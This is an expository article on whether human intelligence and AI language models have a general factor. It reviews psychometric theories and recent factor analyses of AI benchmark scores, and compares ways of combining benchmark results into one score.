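Suppose there are 1,000 elements of equal importance, each person's strength in one element is unrelated to their strength in any other, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If each test draws on a random half, two tests use 500 elements each and share about 250. Their expected correlation is the shared number divided by the number in each test, or 250/500 = 0.5. (When the tests draw on different fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, it is √(p₁p₂).)

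When n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first principal component accounts for a share of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. For ten such tests with r = 0.5, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 per cent, which is within the range that Krakauer gives for people. Yet the model contains no general ability. Each element has a (½)¹⁰ chance of being used in all ten tests, so only about one of the 1,000 is likely to be common to them all.

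Shalizi simulated a more varied version of Thomson's model, with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance in his first run and 29 per cent on average over a thousand runs. The first run also passed a standard test of whether one factor was enough to explain the correlations. Scores from real intelligence tests fail that test, so a single factor fits Thomson's simple model better than it fits real scores. Shalizi uses the model to show that the usual evidence for a common cause would look the same even if there were no common cause, and does not present it as a realistic picture of thought.

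In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's elements are general ability cut into pieces. Any element can help with any test, and the fraction of elements a test uses plays the same role as its loading on g. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how the mind would divide a problem among so many elements and combine the partial solutions.

The first objection is partly right. In the worked example, people do differ in the total strength of their 1,000 elements, and this total would correlate with each test at about 0.71. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) uses the bonds model to propose a measure of individual ability. So Thomson's theory lets psychologists rank people approximately by one number, but that number is a total of many unrelated elements, and there is no single mechanism for it to measure.

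Other critics of sampling argue that a narrow test should use few elements, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. They also point out that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust.

**Mutualism.** Abilities might also correlate because they help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to learn from books, which improves the child's reasoning, which in turn makes new words easier to learn. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, expressed this idea with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. The growth of ability i is

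dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on a person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

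Suppose there are only two abilities and M is 0.25 in both directions. Someone whose limits are 100 and 60 then reaches about 123 and 91. If the two limits vary equally but independently across people, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47, and this correlation comes entirely from development. With many abilities, weak links between some of them are enough to produce correlations, and a few links can be negative.

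The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to imply that correlations build up through childhood. According to van der Maas and colleagues, a rebuttal by van der Maas and Kan showed that Gignac's main premise was incorrect. Another difficulty is that practice at one skill often transfers only weakly to others. The model requires some transfer, though it can be weak.

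Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 as a more psychologically detailed version of sampling theory. Each test item requires several processes. Some belong to one domain, such as language, while others control attention and working memory in many domains. Tests require these general processes more often than the specialised ones, so different tests overlap most in the general processes. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) explains that no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

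The general processes can also act as bottlenecks. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021), in this theory strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but not among the general processes. Someone who has trouble keeping attention on a task may therefore do badly on both verbal and spatial tests, even if they are good with words and shapes. This would explain why working memory correlates strongly with g.

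Correlations alone cannot show which of these theories is right. Bartholomew and colleagues find Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. If the links between all abilities are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Experiments could help, because mutualism implies that improving one ability during childhood should improve others later. The theories are also compatible with one another, and van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may be partly true.

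### Gould and Gardner

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a physical thing. A researcher calculates a factor from a table of correlations, names it, and then speaks of it as something in people's heads. Gould added that the same correlations could be described in other ways, as the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had done using several separate factors with no dominant one.

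Spearman's later work is easier to criticize fairly than what he wrote in 1904. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he came to link g to "mental energy". In 1904 he was more careful, calling "thingness" a crutch for popular thought and leaving the nature of the general factor for later research.

Psychometricians, who measure mental traits, reply that g can be a useful dimension without being an object in the brain. They add that Thurstone's factors correlate unless the analysis forces them not to, and that g can be extracted from those correlations. They also have evidence that g does not depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95.

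This last finding is good evidence against the view that g is an accident of one set of tests, but it doesn't establish a common cause. In Thomson's model, the total scores from two separate batteries of twenty tests would correlate at about 0.95 because both batteries sample the same pool of elements. Gould was right that factor analysis cannot show that g is a thing, but g could still be a stable summary of how people differ.

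The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected g for a different reason. He relied less on test correlations than on evidence that abilities can vary independently, such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare another, or prodigies who excel in a single field. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of plants, animals and other things in nature.

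Psychometricians answer that abilities can be distinct and still correlate. Spearman's best musician was far from the top of the school academically, yet across the boys musical talent correlated at 0.63 with classics. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Most of the tests of purely cognitive abilities had substantial loadings on a general factor, while those involving movement had much lower loadings. Gardner objected that such tests still rely too heavily on language and logic. His list overlaps somewhat with the broad abilities of CHC theory, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call skills such as dancing "intelligence".

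### Intelligence testing and eugenics

Gould also described how people had used mental tests. Francis Galton suggested in the nineteenth century that mental ability was general and partly inherited. He also invented the word "eugenics" for the project of improving a population by influencing who has children. The French psychologist Alfred Binet, however, published his test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he warned against treating their scores as fixed.

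Several leading American psychologists ignored that warning. During the First World War they tested about 1.75 million army recruits. One question was whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher on average, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with the country. Some psychologists nevertheless took low scores as proof that southern and eastern Europeans were innately inferior. Officials also used intelligence tests to classify people as "feeble-minded", and many American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people with that label.

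The philosopher Stephen Cave places these events in a longer history. He argues that people have used claims about superior intelligence to justify colonial rule, racial hierarchies and the power of men over women.

None of this proves that intelligence cannot be measured. The motives of a test's designers do not determine whether its scores correlate or what they predict, and neither a general factor nor its predictive power implies that differences between groups are innate. But a test can rank people consistently while measuring something other than what its designers claim, and many of the army tests' designers were too confident of their explanation to notice that theirs did.

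### Differences within one population

Factor analysis uses only the differences between the people tested, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree adds nothing to the general factor, however important it is to intelligence. Spearman's table would not change if every boy became twice as good at recognising faces. Because a general factor describes differences between people, it is not evidence that each person's brain has a general-purpose mechanism. Van der Maas and colleagues call it a well-known mistake in psychology to infer such a mechanism from a general factor.

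Someone could still apply the weights from one population to a different kind of mind. A machine taking Spearman's six tests might score three standard deviations above the boys' average in mathematics, three below it in pitch, and average in everything else. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The formula would place the machine almost exactly in the middle of the class, although no boy in the school has scores like these. The weights summarise how abilities vary together among the boys, and there's no reason to expect the same pattern among machines.

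Shalizi ran the same kind of analysis on ten features of different car models, including price, weight, engine size and horsepower. The leading factor roughly represented size. It is a reasonable summary of how cars differ, but no one could use it to rank a car against a bicycle, which has no engine.

Researchers have also found general factors in other species, and Ilić and Gignac cite studies of orangutans, dogs and deer. A factor in dogs describes why some dogs do better than others across a range of tests, but it does not measure how far a dog is below an orangutan. To compare the two, researchers would need evidence that the tests measure the same abilities in both species, a condition called measurement invariance. A general factor among AI models would have the same limit, since it would rank the models against one another, not against people.

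## Whether AI models have a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, then analysing the scores as psychologists analyse people's. Since 2023, several groups have done this with samples ranging from 19 to more than 4,000 language models. Most found that benchmarks correlate with one another more strongly than human tests do and that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, but the groups disagree about why.

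### Two early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The models came from a handful of developers, and nine were versions of GPT-3 or its successor InstructGPT. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. A procedure that balances accuracy against simplicity suggested three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33 per cent of the variance, "language modelling" (predicting the next word of ordinary text) for 31 per cent, and reasoning for 17 per cent. The paper concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

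This is less of a problem for a general factor than it sounds, because the three factors also correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and the true correlation may be zero. In a principal component analysis of these three correlations, the first component explains about 60 per cent of the variance, so one could put a general factor above the three, as psychologists put g above the broad abilities. The three-factor model also fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.9. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, and it again sorted the tasks into reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

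A year later, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they collected 3,862 AI models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near copies until 591 were left. Their 12 tests ranged from school arithmetic to medical knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor, but a statistical model with that structure gave impossible values. A model with only one factor fitted poorly. The statistical model that worked had a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

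People's test scores correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the tests themselves. Half of the benchmarks had at least 300 questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so luck affects its total less than a person's. The mean correlation for the six shortest tests was 0.63, still well above the human figure. None of the tests was spatial, so they were also less varied than a full human battery, but even the verbal parts of a standard adult intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

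Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. The questions on an intelligence test are supposed to be new to the person taking it, but a language model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. Ilić and Gignac left the question open, although Krakauer cites them as having concluded that the factor reflected achievement.

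### Results from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method swap these last two figures.) A model's rank in one subject therefore predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second test in the same subject.

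In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Epoch AI judged the other components by parallel analysis, which compares them with those of random tables of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

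Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively weak at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

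The largest sample is in an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compared the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The mean correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle was 0.64. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, but in a conventional analysis the largest of them accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance.

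*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) studied 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently and publishes a leaderboard. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard, so his results are not fully independent of theirs. He tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools, measure anything that academic benchmarks do not. His data covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those 96, the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 and the first component accounted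 for 79 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

Zhu got a different result when he hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, first with one general factor and then with three. Three factors predicted better, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain. The gain appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. On this evidence, a single factor misses a small but real amount of information about the models.

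| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% (largest of three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | – | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some of its figures are shares of all the variance and others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 2026, using a more permissive rule than parallel analysis on data from 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

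### Release dates, size and shared ancestry

Newer models usually beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose that five abilities don't affect one another, but developers improve all five every year. If release date accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each test score and the remaining variance is independent across tests, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.6. The first principal component will then account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68 per cent, of the total variance, which is more than g usually accounts for in people.

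Researchers can correct for this by fitting a trend line to each benchmark and analysing only how far each model falls above or below the line for its date. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's data, the largest of three factors fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the shared variance. The trend over time therefore inflates the general factor, but a large one remains after the correction. The correction may remove too much. Later models have better data and training methods, as Zhu points out, so part of the trend is real progress. If one underlying ability had been growing steadily, subtracting the trend would hide much of it.

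Size can have a similar effect. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns fitted a curve for each puzzle to predict scores from size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across puzzles. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as in people.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is "illusory" and a proxy for model size. When he included size in his statistical analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But he had also rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range. With the rescaling alone, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the rescaling, rather than size, seems to have split the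 factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor.

Even a perfect correlation between model size and the general factor would not rule out general ability, because larger networks may do better on many tests by learning better in general. Size would then be a cause of general ability, not a rival explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor and took roughly this view, comparing parameters to the density of neurons in animal brains. Most of the improvement with size came below ten billion parameters.

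Models are also related to one another. Many developers start from one of a few existing models and train it a little further, and even rival companies train on overlapping parts of the internet. If a sample held a hundred near copies of a strong model and a hundred near copies of a weak one, any two benchmarks would correlate almost perfectly, yet the sample would effectively contain only two models. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 per cent of their models for this reason, although two larger samples gave much the same results. Zhu's configurations raise the same concern, because one model can appear at several effort settings.

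The choice of benchmarks also matters. A new benchmark attracts attention if it distinguishes between current models, especially if even the best ones do badly. A test on which weak models beat strong ones would be good evidence against a general factor, but people might well dismiss it as faulty. Ilić and Gignac did something similar on a small scale when they dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is normal practice in psychology and makes a test more consistent, but it also removes some of the evidence that abilities can vary independently. Most benchmarks also consist of text, which leaves out much of what a battery of tests for humans would include.

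Finally, most models have not taken most tests. Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar scores on the others, which is close to assuming a general factor. Still, filled-in scores can't be the main explanation for the large first component, because Zhu filled in nothing and found a larger one than Epoch AI did. However, he included only models that had taken all 12 tests, and they may not be typical of the rest.

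### The "rise and fall" of the general factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor, which he calls G, has already begun to weaken. He says it was strongest when every developer was building larger versions of much the same network, and declined as they specialised in different methods, such as long chains of reasoning or tool use.

He compiled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the entries were missing. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on five tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

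To show a decline, Krakauer divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond. The share was 92 per cent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent for seven released in the following six months, and 64 per cent for four released after that.

We can learn almost nothing from the last figure. With so few data points, the first component would account for roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average even if the scores of four models on four tests were random. Krakauer says he cannot confirm a second factor with four models and calls the evidence suggestive.

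Krakauer relies more on the earlier part of the decline. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent. He says that general improvement over time cannot explain this, because each period was only a few months long. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second about six. The first therefore gave models more time to improve at everything, which would raise its share. Some benchmarks were also close to saturation by the second period, which would lower the correlations by narrowing the range of scores, as happens in studies of job performance that include only people who were hired. Krakauer found that the first component was larger than expected by chance in each period, but he did not test whether the difference between the periods was.

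His other results favour a single factor. Parallel analysis kept no second component in any of the seven analyses where he could apply it. When he added models to the four-benchmark set one at a time, in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90 per cent.

Krakauer also claims that G hides trade-offs between abilities. He removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that once G is removed, a gain in one ability means a loss in another. For example, knowledge "trades off against code".

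The negative mean is a product of the method. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. When the weights are equal, removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. The five remainders must then add up to zero for every model, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. If the remainders all have variance s² and a mean correlation of r, the variance of their sum is

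5s² + 20s²r = 0, and so r = −1/4.

For k tests, the mean correlation is −1/(k − 1). Five tests therefore give a mean of about −0.25 even without trade-offs between abilities, which is close to Krakauer's −0.24. Similarly, if a teacher subtracted each pupil's average mark from that pupil's marks in five subjects, the results would correlate negatively, but this would not mean that learning French makes pupils worse at history.

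The mean correlation is fixed, but individual correlations can vary around it. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. This suggests one group of tests for hard reasoning and another for carrying out procedures, although 19 models are too few to be confident. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive, and the lowest, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, was 0.47. Models that were good for their date at one kind of test were usually good at the other too, so the grouping does not show a trade-off between the two.

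Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. One passage reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, and 28 pairs require eight. Elsewhere Krakauer refers to 15 correlations for the five-benchmark set, which has only ten pairs. The lowest correlation is 0.42 in the set of eight and 0.04 in the set of six, so it matters which set a claim is about. All the reported correlations are positive, and the mistakes do not affect the main finding of a strong general factor.

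### One underlying ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could each produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers still pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

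Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not AI models had a general ability. Suppose ten skills had nothing in common and each required its own training data. A rich developer could buy plenty of data for all ten, while a poor one could buy only a little for each. The rich developer's model would score higher on every test, and a factor analysis would show a strong general factor that actually measured budgets. Thomson used his model to raise the same problem for human tests.

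The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world better.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks where a model acts over many steps, and its models became very good at these without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and such small differences could still occur in a mostly deep world. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces where a model practises the tasks of one industry.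 If skill transferred freely between tasks, developers would have less reason to buy so much specialised data. This evidence isn't decisive either, because training on specialised tasks might also improve performance on others.

The answer matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, models could keep improving at everything, but only as long as developers could pay for each improvement. In the deep world, they would also get better at tasks nobody had trained them for.

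Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should if the factor reflects a deep underlying ability. But developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar, adapting three psychological tests for ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But one of the tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the model completes a visual pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true value of that last correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' training data may also have included many similar puzzles, since Raven's matrices are a famous test.

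A more direct test would be to make two copies of a model, train one of them further on a single subject such as programming, and compare both on unrelated tasks. In the deep world, the trained copy would do better on most of those tasks, while in the contingent world it would improve only at programming. If the result were in between, the size of the gain in other subjects would show how much the training transfers. Training different copies on different subjects would also show whether some kinds of training transfer more widely than others, which a correlation between finished models cannot reveal.

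Burnell and colleagues found some indirect evidence that performance depends on more than one ability by comparing models with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If all performance depended on one ability, tuning should not go with higher scores on one factor and lower scores on another. However, instruction tuning teaches a model to write answers instead of continuing ordinary text, so it could easily make next-word prediction worse without affecting any ability that users care about. The 29 models also differed in many other ways, so an experiment with copies of the same model would be better evidence.

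## How many scores become one

Even when benchmarks correlate strongly, anyone who wants a single score for each model has to choose which tests to include, how to put their results on a common scale, how heavily to weight each test, and how far a strength in one ability may offset a weakness in another. Most published indices state their weights. The other choices get less attention, but they can change a ranking just as easily.

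### Putting tests on a common scale

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly. Others have judges compare two models' answers and turn the wins and losses into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the higher-rated model should win about ten times for each loss. Someone has to convert an Elo rating before averaging it with a percentage.

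Artificial Analysis, which publishes an Intelligence Index for language models, converts a model's rating on AA-Briefcase, its own test of long office projects, to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An extra 100 rating points add 5 percentage points to the model's test score. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15 per cent, this raises the model's index score by 0.75 points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 rating points would raise the index score by 1.5 points. The weight would still be 15 per cent, but differences between models on this test would count twice as much.

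Percentages can hide weights in the same way. If all the models score between 88 and 92 on one test and between 10 and 70 on another, an average with equal weights mostly follows the second test. A common remedy is to rescale each test so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, but then the result depends on which models are in the comparison:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average after rescaling |
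|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| R | 60 | 10 | 0 |

If R had scored 0 on Test 1 instead of 60, P's average would stay at 90, but Q's would rise to 94, because Q's 70 would be close to P's 80 on the stretched scale. Q would take the lead even though P's and Q's own test scores had not changed.

### When a strength may offset a weakness

Imagine two systems that take three tests. A scores 90, 90 and 10, while B scores 60 on all three. Whether A or B is better overall depends on how much A's two high scores can make up for its low one. Mathematicians have a family of averages, called power means, that covers the range of possible answers. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is

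Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, in which a point gained on one test cancels a point lost on another. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

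| Rule | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 63.3 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 43.3 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 24.5 | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

A leads only if p is above about 0.79. The rule also affects which improvements raise the combined score most. If A's developers raise its lowest score from 10 to 20, its arithmetic mean goes up by 3 points and its geometric mean by 11.

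The intended use sometimes favours one rule. Suppose the scores are success rates. If there are three separate jobs, one for each ability, A will complete 1.9 of them on average and B 1.8, so A ranks higher, as it does under the arithmetic mean. But if a single job has three steps, one for each ability, and fails when any step fails, A finishes it 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B 22 per cent, assuming the steps succeed or fail independently. B then ranks higher, as it does under the geometric mean. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

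### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the most prominent attempt to score machines' general intelligence as a single percentage, uses the arithmetic mean. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten abilities from CHC theory and makes each worth 10 per cent, so a system that reaches the standard on all ten scores 100 per cent.

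| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on every ability, so it scores higher overall under any positive weights. But the totals depend on how the abilities are grouped. Three of the ten concern memory, where GPT-5 is weak. If those three were merged into one and the resulting eight abilities weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 65 per cent. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were merged instead, where it is strong, it would score 47 per cent.

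Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many possible configurations and warn that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90 per cent overall but 0 per cent on storing memories. It would forget everything between conversations, which they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. An arithmetic mean does not reflect this limit, because a one-point gain in mathematics adds as much to the total as a one-point gain in memory, even if memory is much weaker.

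### A stricter average

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published in the same month, Fourati (2025) objects to letting strengths offset weaknesses so freely. He keeps the ten scores but calculates their power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's falls from his starting total of 58 per cent to 24.

Almost all of the drop for GPT-5 comes from its memory score of 0. A single score of 0 makes the power mean 0 whenever p is zero or negative, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor, set at one millionth of full marks in the results he reports. With a floor of one percentage point, the same calculation would give GPT-5 about 36 per cent instead of 24. The total would rise by about 12 points because of a change in the memory score that few people would consider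 large.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a memory-storage score of 30 per cent. Its arithmetic mean would be 61, only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but by his formula its coherence score would more than double, to about 55. He presents this as a benefit, because it shows developers which weakness to fix. However, it also means that his score depends less on the general balance of a system's abilities than on whether any of them is close to zero.

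He gives several reasons for the stricter rule. People's abilities depend on one another, as when poor working memory limits reasoning, and engineers know that a complex system can be only as good as its weakest component. The argument is reasonable for work that needs every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a model without lasting memory to struggle on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, even if it can process a very long text at once. But GPT-5's zero for storing memories did not stop it from getting full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

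Fourati also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on two different scales are not comparable. ARC-AGI-2 also does not test whether a model remembers earlier conversations, and GPT-5's failure to do so is the main reason its coherence score is low.

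The result also depends on where the rule is applied, because each of the ten scores is itself a weighted sum of narrower ones. GPT-5's 70 per cent for reasoning includes full marks for deduction and a zero for working out unstated sorting rules from feedback. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean inside this domain, the 70 becomes 19. He concludes that even 24 per cent is an upper bound. But dividing abilities more finely produces more zeros, for people as well as machines, so a strict rule applied to a long enough list would give everyone a score near zero.

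The choice of average also changes the order of real models. Fourati applied his method to four models on 17 benchmarks, using results that Google published when it released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led on 16 of the 17 and had the best coherence score, 67 per cent, so the choice of average hardly affected first place, but it did affect second. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the arithmetic mean but trails it by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean, mainly because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent on a test of reading computer screens where Claude scored 36.2. Both papers predate the models of 2026, so their percentages describe an earlier generation of AI.

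### Benchmarks as voters

A developer who distrusts the numbers could use only the order in which each benchmark places the models. Combining these orders is then like an election, with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy four modest conditions when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters:

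- The method accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a complete overall ranking without cycles.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, X is above Y in the result.
- Whether X finishes above Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where anyone places a third candidate.
- No voter is a "dictator", whose preferences between candidates always decide the result.

Average rank, a popular way to combine benchmarks, fails the third condition. Suppose three benchmarks rank the models X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y has the best average rank, 1.6, against 1.8 for X and 2.6 for Z. If someone removes Z, the worst of the three, X's average improves to 1.4 while Y's stays at 1.6, and X wins. A company could therefore lose first place because another company released a weak model.

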